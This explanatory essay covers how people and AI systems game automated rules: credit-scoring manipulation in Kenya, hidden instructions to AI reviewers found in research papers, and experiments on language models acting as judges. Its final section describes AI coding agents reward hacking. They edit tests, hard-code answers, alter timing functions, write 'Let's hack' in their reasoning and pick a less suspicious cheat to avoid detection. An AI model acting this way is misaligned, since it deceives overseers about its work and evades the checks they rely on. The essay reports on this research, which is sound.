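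Participants who saw the standard formula made an estimated 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts, though either difference could be due to chance. Those who did not see it tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Across all the rules, 75 percent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 38 percent when they did not.

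The researchers measured each rule's error by the typical gap between what it paid people and what they should have received for their true characteristics:

| Rule | Error with formula hidden | Error with formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23 percent. If a lender had switched to the other rule when it published the formula, the error would have risen by only 9.3 percent. For the income rule alone, however, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance.

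The gain is useful but modest. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income even before anyone manipulated it, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. Participants also had only a week with each challenge and could win at most $10. Real lenders face people with more time and more at stake. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

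### Writing for AI reviewers and recruiters

Language models now read many of the applications and manuscripts that only people used to read, and writers have adjusted. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers, by authors at 14 institutions, that contained instructions for AI reviewers to be favorable, typically hidden in white or tiny type that a person would overlook. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Seventeen is a very small number of papers, but it includes only the attempts that reporters could find.

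People also adapt to what they believe a machine rewards. In experiments with more than 13,000 participants, Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who thought an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional. Like the Kenyans who didn't see the formula, they were acting on a guess. An employer who wanted intuitive people might therefore miss them even if its software weighted both traits equally.

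Some adjustments to automated screening may well help applicants without making them any better at the job. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that language models favored résumés they had generated. Applicants who used the same model as the recruiter were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

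AI has also made good writing easy to produce, which can hurt capable applicants even when a human does the hiring. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on the website Freelancer.com. A tailored letter had been a good sign because it took effort, but it became much less informative once software could write one in seconds. Using a model, they estimate that if letters conveyed nothing, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

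### What the remedies cost

Secrecy is the simplest defense, and it worked for a while in Nairobi. Colombia also chose it, introducing a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found people manipulating the new system too. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Secrecy then favors people with good connections or the patience to experiment. It also prevents honest people from finding out what they must do to qualify or whether the machine has made a mistake, which is information that Robodebt recipients needed.

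Random audits keep the rule public and make only the checking unpredictable. Suppose the lender checks one approved application in ten against bank records and fines anyone who faked points $6,000. Faking now costs an expected $600 in fines plus at least $50 for the points, and the total is more than the loan is worth. The lender can return the pass mark to 60, and qualified applicants pay nothing. This is fairer to them than a mark of 72, provided the auditors can recognize faking. But the fine is nearly ten times the value of the loan, so a wrong accusation would be disastrous for an honest borrower. Two people who faked the same points could also be treated unequally, with one fined and the other never checked.

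People can also learn from audits how to evade them. Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak studied a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile. Random inspections reduced illegal sales much more than inspections on a predictable schedule, but more frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned faster how to hide the fish.

Many companies revise their rules whenever people seem to have learned them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with one behavior that predicted well but was easy to fake, using numbers chosen to make manipulation especially harmful. The standard rule gave the behavior a lot of weight and did badly once people reacted. The revised rule gave it almost no weight, so people stopped faking it and it appeared informative again. The next revision restored the weight, and the rules alternated indefinitely. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, repeated revision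 did nearly as well as the rule designed to account for manipulation after about four rounds, then became somewhat worse.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that in a similar simulation the rule could eventually stop changing if revisions used all the past data, but only after more than a thousand of them. Each revision would penalize people who had made honest plans under the previous rule.

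An enforcer can also rely on features that are hard to fake. In Kenya, incoming calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing texts. Complex patterns were harder to manipulate than simple counts, but they are also harder for an honest person to understand. The researchers' rule gave texts less weight but didn't drop them, because excluding everything easy to fake would discard useful information.

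Features that people cannot easily fake are often hard to change even when they have good reason to. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a government system that asks dozens of questions about how people live and what they own, predicts their income and charges them a share of it for health coverage. A family that has lost its income may still own what it bought in better years, so the system may charge it a share of money it doesn't have. Letting families alter their answers could prevent this, but it would also make the system easy to cheat.

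### Whether a fixed rule must lose

The lender's pass mark of 72 would keep working as long as faking a point cost $50. Applicants who keep learning defeat it by finding a cheaper way to fake points. If a website began selling points for $10 each, even an applicant with a true score of 41 could afford a score of 100, and no pass mark could separate qualified people from the rest. Language models have similarly made cover letters less useful for identifying qualified applicants.

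One clever person can also make a rule easier for everyone else to game. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to share ways to game Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge takes time to spread, the researchers suggest that an enforcer start with a lenient threshold and raise it gradually. This would spare honest people some of the burden at first, but only if someone monitors how people respond and has the authority to change the threshold.

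In Colombia the formula stayed the same while the drop at 47 grew for about five years. The researchers in Nairobi improved their fixed rule by first paying people to game its parts, to learn how hard each kind of faking was. They could measure this only for methods people had already discovered.

A fixed rule is safer when the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what the rule-makers wanted, because people who look for easier ways to comply then serve its purpose. Someone still has to keep checking that no easier way has appeared. If the founders of a regime had a machine enforce their rules for generations, people would have all that time to look for an easier way to comply.

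## Whether AI judges follow the letter or the purpose

Someone who understands a rule's purpose can refuse to accept some of the easy ways of technically complying with it. A loan officer who noticed an applicant moving the same money back and forth between accounts could ignore the transfers, even if they raised the applicant's score above the pass mark. A language model might be able to do the same, so experiments on language models can test part of the claim that automated enforcement follows the letter of a rule but not its purpose.

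Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 60 miles an hour" is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance what drivers must do. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a court has to decide afterward whether 50 was reasonable in fog. The rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it permits 60 in the fog and forbids 65 on an empty road to the hospital. The standard gives the enforcer more discretion, so it can handle both situations if the enforcer has good judgment.

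Legal formalism is the view that judges should decide cases by applying the existing law to the facts, whatever they think of the result. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to policy, morality and their feelings about the parties, and many think this is often good. A formalist can be less literal than Merton's official. She may read a statute in light of what the legislature wanted and still refuse to let a defendant's charm affect the verdict.

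### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Kloehn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution also needed to prove that he had directed his support specifically toward the crimes.

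Each of the 31 judges received an earlier decision that favored either upholding or reversing the conviction. The decision was not binding, but judges normally give such precedents weight. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but only the defendant's character had a clear effect.

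In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When precedent favored conviction, about 40 percent of the judges upheld Horvat's conviction and all of them upheld Vuković's, while GPT-4o upheld Horvat's in 100 percent of its runs and Vuković's in 96 percent. The defendant's character had no detectable effect on GPT-4o's decisions, and 91 law students who had judged the same appeal decided much as it did.

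When precedent favored reversal, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, but it still did so roughly three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased toward affirming lower courts.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, but Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant, and GPT-4.1 did too at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of character because it had read summaries of the longest documents, whereas the newer models read everything in full. That explanation is doubtful, because by their own description those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o also read in full.

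Their explanation for GPT-4o's formalism is more plausible. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, even though it seems to have influenced them. A model that learns from published opinions learns the reasons judges give, which may not be the reasons they acted on.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case in which a driver had severely injured a friend riding with him. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap.

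The researchers asked some judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires them to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a standard tells them to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case and use its law. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied which friend seemed more deserving, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

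Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times and then tried other models.

| | Followed Wyoming's rule | Followed South Dakota's standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 77% (10 of 13) | 46% (22 of 48) | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges or on any of the models, so the influence of character in the war-crimes appeal may not be typical of how judges decide.

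Some judges may have departed from the expected answer because they wanted to do justice. The judges applied the cap 31 percent of the time, while the expected answers required it 46 percent of the time. Two judges refused to apply Kansas law even under Wyoming's rule, both citing a public policy exception.

Many others made a mistake. Of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two friends lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but only where they lived when it happened mattered. A judge who overlooks this isn't using discretion to serve the law's purpose. Judges in a real court would have more time and the help of clerks, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often they make such errors.

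Spamann and Klerman (2023) note in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a short summary of the experiment, that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as Wyoming's rule would require. Habit might explain this, much as Merton's idea of trained incapacity would predict, but the experiment did not test for it.

### Guide dogs and parrots

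In neither experiment did the letter of a rule clearly conflict with its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, created such conflicts with short stories. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing its customers. Different people then arrive:

| Who arrives | Breaks the letter | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
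| A woman with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Two friends without animals | No | No |

Another story involves a ban on shoes meant to keep an apartment clean. One visitor wears brand-new shoes, and another comes in barefoot with filthy feet. A strictly literal official would turn away the service dog and the visitor in new shoes but admit the parrot and the barefoot visitor.

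The researchers asked 115 people and four models to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Half of the stories had been online for some time, so the models might have memorized people's answers to them. The researchers wrote the other half after the models' training had ended.

Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected the ratings given by people and by every model. In the new stories, breaking the letter raised people's ratings by about 2.8 points and the models' ratings by 2.6 to 3.5. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points. People relied on the letter slightly less in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected. All four models shifted in the same way, which memorization is unlikely to explain.

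The models differed in how closely they followed the letter of a rule. In a related experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus came close to an official who applies rules literally, finding a violation in 89 to 98 percent of the cases that broke only the letter and in 18 to 24 percent of those that defeated only the purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 54 to 70 percent of the first kind of case and 46 to 49 percent of the second.

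In July 2026 the researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that a rule's letter and its purpose both still affected the models' judgments. Giving the models more computation for reasoning had no detectable effect on most of them, though Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the letter.

People changed in the opposite direction when they had more time. In an earlier experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the letter than those who had to answer within four seconds. Literalism can therefore result from reflection. Some people may at first feel that the service dog is fine, then decide after more thought that it does break the rule, even if the restaurant ought to let it in.

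### Why the results seem to conflict

GPT-5 looks like a rigid formalist in the accident case, while the models in the dog stories look responsive to purpose. Much of this apparent conflict comes from confusing sympathy with purpose. The law punishes people who help armies commit atrocities, and Horvat's later remorse does not make his help less harmful. A judge who ignores his remorse does not compromise the law's purpose, and she treats Horvat and Vuković equally, which is a purpose of law in general.

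Reluctance to apply the damages cap is closer to a concern for purpose, since damages are supposed to compensate the victim. But the cap is meant to limit awards, and its defenders argue that juries tend to award too much for injuries that are hard to value. A judge who avoids the cap puts compensation ahead of limiting awards, although the Kansas legislature had already chosen between those purposes.

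Discretion can defeat a law's purpose as well as its letter. New York judges were supposed to base bail decisions only on the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. In a study that Posner and Saran discuss, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a machine-learning model predicted this risk better than the judges did. They estimated that using it could reduce jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, which the bail law was intended to exclude.

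The studies also used different standards of success. Nunes and colleagues compared the models with ordinary people, so a model did well if its judgments resembled theirs. In the accident case, the experimenters fixed the correct answer in advance, so a model that decided as the judges did would have done badly.

That correct answer is open to question. South Dakota's standard tells judges to consider where the injury and the careless driving occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centered. Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who weighed these factors and chose the law of the place of the accident was necessarily wrong. If that choice was acceptable, the 52 percent figure understates how often the judges followed the law. The answer is much clearer under Wyoming's rule, where the comparison is between 77 percent and 100 percent, but only 13 judges faced that version.

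Posner and Saran nevertheless argue that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and few people would want students as judges. This does not follow, because people may want experienced judges for their skill at assessing witnesses or managing a trial, and students could still be just as good at the one task the experiment tested.

Another difference is that the dog stories state the rule's purpose in one sentence, so the models did not have to discover it or choose among several. The stories show that a model can use a purpose it is given, but a real statute may have purposes that legislators never wrote down or agreed on.

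### How far instructions change the answer

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that models badly handle conflicts between a legal rule and what seems just in a particular case. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, used stories about such conflicts to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

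People balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

Suppose a lease allows eviction for any late payment, and a tenant pays a day late because her bank's computers failed. Most people would probably let her stay but still expect her to pay on time next month. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe might evict her if its instructions mentioned only the lease, or treat the deadline as meaningless if they mentioned only fairness. Neither answer serves the deadline's purpose of getting the landlord his rent reliably. Bar-Ilan University's page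 on Katz's research, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar result for contracts. When the other party faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared it.

In the war-crimes appeal, by contrast, instructions hardly moved GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried six ways of making it decide more like the judges:

- They asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case.
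- They told it to take sympathy into account. It mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.
- They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped explorers who eat one of their companions, in which five fictional judges disagree about the law. Asked how these judges would rule on Horvat, it predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention.
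- They told it to adopt each of several legal philosophies itself. It upheld Horvat's conviction every time, and as a "realist" it merely added policy arguments for the same result.
- They asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Character now made a difference, but as they describe it, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic man.
- They told it that it was a subject in a social science experiment. It still followed precedent and ignored character.

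GPT-4o could therefore describe how a realist would reach a different result, but did not reach one when told to be a realist. This may be compatible with Katz and Zamir's findings. Horvat had helped an army commit atrocities, so justice arguably favored convicting him, and an instruction to look beyond the law need not have changed the verdict.

Instructions with no bearing on the case should not affect a model's judgment, and in the dog stories they had little effect. Nunes and colleagues tried four general instructions and reversed the rating scale. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.77. Wording may matter more in longer legal questions. Posner and Saran cite work by Brandon Waldon and colleagues in which slight changes of wording often produced markedly different answers.

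Models also tend toward particular readings when nobody tells them how to interpret a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models on 56 general rules of the kind that developers write into AI constitutions. Most models leaned toward broad readings based on purpose, though for a few rules, such as one against offending non-Western cultures, most leaned toward narrow readings. An operator who gives no instruction therefore accepts the model's default approach, probably without knowing what it is.

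### One model for every case

The models also varied less than people. In the dog stories, the standard deviation of people's ratings of the same case was 1.16, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, even though Nunes and colleagues had set each model's level of randomness to match human variation as closely as they could. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences differed much less than the judges'.

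Consistency is usually an advantage, since two people who commit the same assault should not get different sentences because they drew different judges. But AI models are not always consistent. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, whom Posner and Saran also cite, repeatedly asked several older models the same legal questions, and some models changed their answers on up to half of the questions.

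An AI judge can decide consistently and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where the friends lived in every version of the accident case, which was the expected answer in South Dakota but the wrong one in Wyoming. If Wyoming courts had relied on GPT-4.1, they would have applied the wrong law in every such case.

A small calculation shows what independent judges add. Suppose a judge has an 80 percent chance of answering a new legal question correctly. If three judges think independently and the majority decides, the chance of a correct answer is:

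0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If a model has a 0.8 chance of answering a legal question correctly, three copies that always agree have the same chance, and an appeal from one copy to another is pointless. If the question comes up in 1,000 cases, independent judges who are each right 80% of the time will get about 200 wrong, while the model will get all of them right or all of them wrong. Real judges read one another's decisions and copy one another's mistakes, so the actual difference between judges and the model is smaller. But judges do disagree, and a higher court can see from their disagreement that a question needs its attention.

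A uniform error is easier to correct once someone finds it, as the single declaration against Robodebt showed. Until then, people can exploit it. A lawyer who knows which model will decide her case can test a thousand versions of her argument on it before filing one.

This may happen first outside the courts. The University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, mentions an AI arbitration system that the American Arbitration Association developed. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

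### Where the judgment goes

*The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, a post by Surden and Andrew Coan (2024), argues that asking a model to interpret a constitution moves personal judgment to other stages of the decision but does not remove it. Even if the model applies the law without error, the person using it still makes contestable choices at those stages.

In the experiments, the choice between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 determined whether the accident victim in the Wyoming version got the right law. Katz and Zamir's results depended largely on whether a model was told to follow "the law" or "justice". Someone also has to decide which documents the model reads and whether to tell it what a rule is for. These choices resemble the ones Bovens and Zouridis attributed to system designers, except that an instruction in ordinary English is much easier to write and change than a program.

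Some judges hope AI models can at least make the meaning of words more objective. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the outcome of the case did not depend on it. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that consulting models this way makes judging more objective. The judge still has to choose the model and the question, and decide what to do if two models disagree.

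Moving judgment to an earlier stage could be an improvement. A person who writes instructions before any dispute arises doesn't know who will benefit from them, and she can publish them for others to criticize. Legislatures do something similar when they replace a standard with a rule. But a purchasing office or a software company may choose the model, and the losing party can hardly appeal against that choice.

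In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner regards choosing a model as choosing among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice on several systems. Parties who expect AI to settle their disputes could also name a "model of record" in the contract. This would make the choice visible and give both sides a say, though the model may no longer be available when a dispute arises.

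Stating the purpose of a rule for the machine requires judgment too. The restaurant can explain that it wants to prevent noisy interruptions, but somebody has to interpret that explanation and decide whether it covers a silent dog that frightens the customers. The problem is worse for a constitution. Coan and Surden (2025), in the longer article behind the post, point to the age of the US Constitution, its general language and the difficulty of amending it. The people who wrote "equal protection" into it can no longer explain what they meant, and their descendants disagree. A machine could apply one account of that purpose faithfully in every case, but whoever wrote that account would have exercised the discretion that many separate judges exercise now.

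## AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

In those experiments, AI models judged whether people had followed a rule. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running programs and taking other actions, has to meet a standard itself, and it can sometimes do so without doing the task. Suppose a city has an agent enforce its building code and scores it by how many violations it gets corrected. The agent could raise its score by marking unrepaired violations as corrected. It would then displace the goal even if it understood the purpose of every rule in the code.

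Researchers have mostly studied such reward hacking in agents that write software, because a program can check their work automatically.

### How a score shapes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They later use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests. For work that no test can check, such as giving helpful advice, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

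The reward is a proxy in both cases. Suppose a developer wants a program that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 9, 11 and 15. A program that stores only those four answers passes every test, though it may be wrong about 13. The training algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces the stored answers as strongly as a real solution.

### Quality that rises and then falls

In 2022 three OpenAI researchers, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured what happens as a model is pushed harder toward a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* a large reward model took the place of people:

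1. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher.
2. Smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. These were the proxies.
3. The researchers optimized a language model against a proxy. They either used reinforcement learning or left the model unchanged, had it write *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, a method called best-of-*n*.
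4. The gold model scored the results.

The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell as optimization continued. For best-of-*n*, it followed a simple formula:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones (*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*). The coefficient α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the scores would be:

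| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, choosing the best of 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. The researchers found the formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

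Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. The fall in the gold score also ruled out the simplest explanation, that the proxy's errors were independent and bell-shaped like those in the building inspectors' examination. With such errors, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score.

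The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiments do not show where the peak lies for real human preferences. They do show that optimizing for a proxy can help up to a point and then do harm.

More data moves that point only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a newer gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the amount of optimization (*d*²), whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so a developer could usefully optimize about twice as much, but the best achievable improvement would rise by only about 41 percent.

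### Goals that leave things out

A proxy can also measure some things accurately and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world to improve whatever its goal mentions. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The total value is the sum of all four. Users' limited attention forces a trade-off, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

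Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being and little of the rest:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy improves throughout, but the total value peaks midway and ends below where it started.

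Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under certain conditions the damage has no limit. Optimizing any fixed goal that omits something people value will eventually push the total below any level one cares to name. The conditions are:

- People always prefer more of each thing they value, but the things compete for limited resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when each additional unit of something matters less and less compared with what it costs.
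- At least one omitted thing can become bad enough to outweigh the gains. In the table the loss stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.
- The robot keeps optimizing the same goal indefinitely.

A real enforcer has a budget and limited powers, so it may never get near such extremes. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

If the robot could avoid changing anything its goal omits, every improvement in a suitably chosen proxy would be a real improvement. But the designers would have to stop it from affecting things they had not thought to list. They could also revise the goal repeatedly, so that it always covered what mattered most at the time. The owners of the website would revise theirs at the midway point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated revision works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react and does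 not interfere with the revisions.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to a contract, which can never provide for every event. People who sign contracts often plan to renegotiate later or rely on an adjudicator to fill the gaps, but founders who have died can rely only on an adjudicator.

### Which errors make a proxy harmful

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as selection on a proxy becomes stricter, one of which is the benign case of the building inspectors' examination. The outcome depends partly on whether the goal and the errors have thin tails or thick ones, which make extreme values fairly common.

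| Outcome | What happens to the goal | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The goal has a thick tail and the errors a thin one |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the proxy becomes less informative | Both have thin tails |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | The errors have a thick tail and are independent of the goal |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The errors have a thick tail and the largest ones go with low values of the goal |

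If the goal and the errors both have thick tails, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. In the case constructed to show the strong outcome, a somewhat thinner tail made the goal fall faster, so the harm depends on how the errors are related to the goal as well as on the thickness of the tail.

For example, suppose an agent writes several programs and submits the one that scores highest. Each program's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In the first case, the grader makes ordinary errors, so each score is off by a random amount of up to 10 points in either direction. In the second and third cases, the score equals the quality, except that one program in 1,000 triggers a fault in the grader and scores 1,000. The fault affects good and bad programs alike in the second case, and only worthless ones in the third.

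| Programs written | Average quality: ordinary errors | Average quality: fault affects any program | Average quality: fault affects only worthless programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 89.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.1 | 68.3 | 36.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

When the grader makes only ordinary errors, searching through more programs helps. If a grading fault can affect any program, a very long search is useless, because the agent does no better than submitting a program at random. If the fault affects only worthless programs, a very long search is harmful. Reward hacking can resemble this last case, since a program that attacks the grader often doesn't attempt the task.

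A developer who tested the agent with up to 100 programs would notice little wrong in any column. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should limit how much they optimize it. They add that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, so a model trained on a flawless reward would still fall short of it. Their case for caution is reasonable, but they also treat the strong outcome as the plausible default, and being unable to rule it out does not make it likely.

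### How often models cheat

By 2025 reward hacking was common in tests of leading models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June of that year that models such as OpenAI's o3 had found sophisticated ways to cheat. In one case a model changed the function that told the time, so the test of its speed gave a false result.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results from trying different instructions. With the original instructions, the model hacked in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate only to 70 percent. When the model was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. Some of these differences could be due to chance if METR made few attempts with each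 instruction, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behavior.

It can be hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests has cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, a test might require the program to report that 7 is not prime. They told models to follow the written description of the task, so any model that passed must have disobeyed that instruction.

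On one set of realistic tasks, each involving several files of code, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time. On simpler tasks with the same kind of altered test, it cheated 2.9 percent of the time. Models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, which the instructions forbade.
- They added an exception for the case being tested, such as a line that returns "not prime" for 7.
- They counted how often the test called the program and changed the answer accordingly.
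- They returned an object designed to count as equal to anything the test compared it with.

In tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often. These rates come from impossible tasks and would presumably be lower in ordinary work. But rules sometimes conflict there too, and Soviet factory directors also falsified more when shortages put the target out of reach.

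Models have continued to cheat in 2026. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

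Cheating also occurs in everyday use, though severe cases are much rarer. The research group Transluce found severe cases of overstating success or evading checks in nearly 2 percent of real coding sessions.

Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except for GPT models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found the opposite. Opportunities to cheat vary by task, so a single cheating rate for "AI models" would mean little.

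### Whether the models knew

Some models edited tests even after their instructions had forbidden it. Some also wrote about cheating in their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before answering. Rogero quotes OpenAI models in training that wrote "Let's hack" and "We can circumvent verify to always return true." According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model once chose a less suspicious submission over a near-perfect but obviously cheated one, and mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning.

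In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72 percent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but these rationales often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. They are also imperfect evidence of what produced an action, just as a judge's written opinion may omit the sympathy that influenced the ruling.

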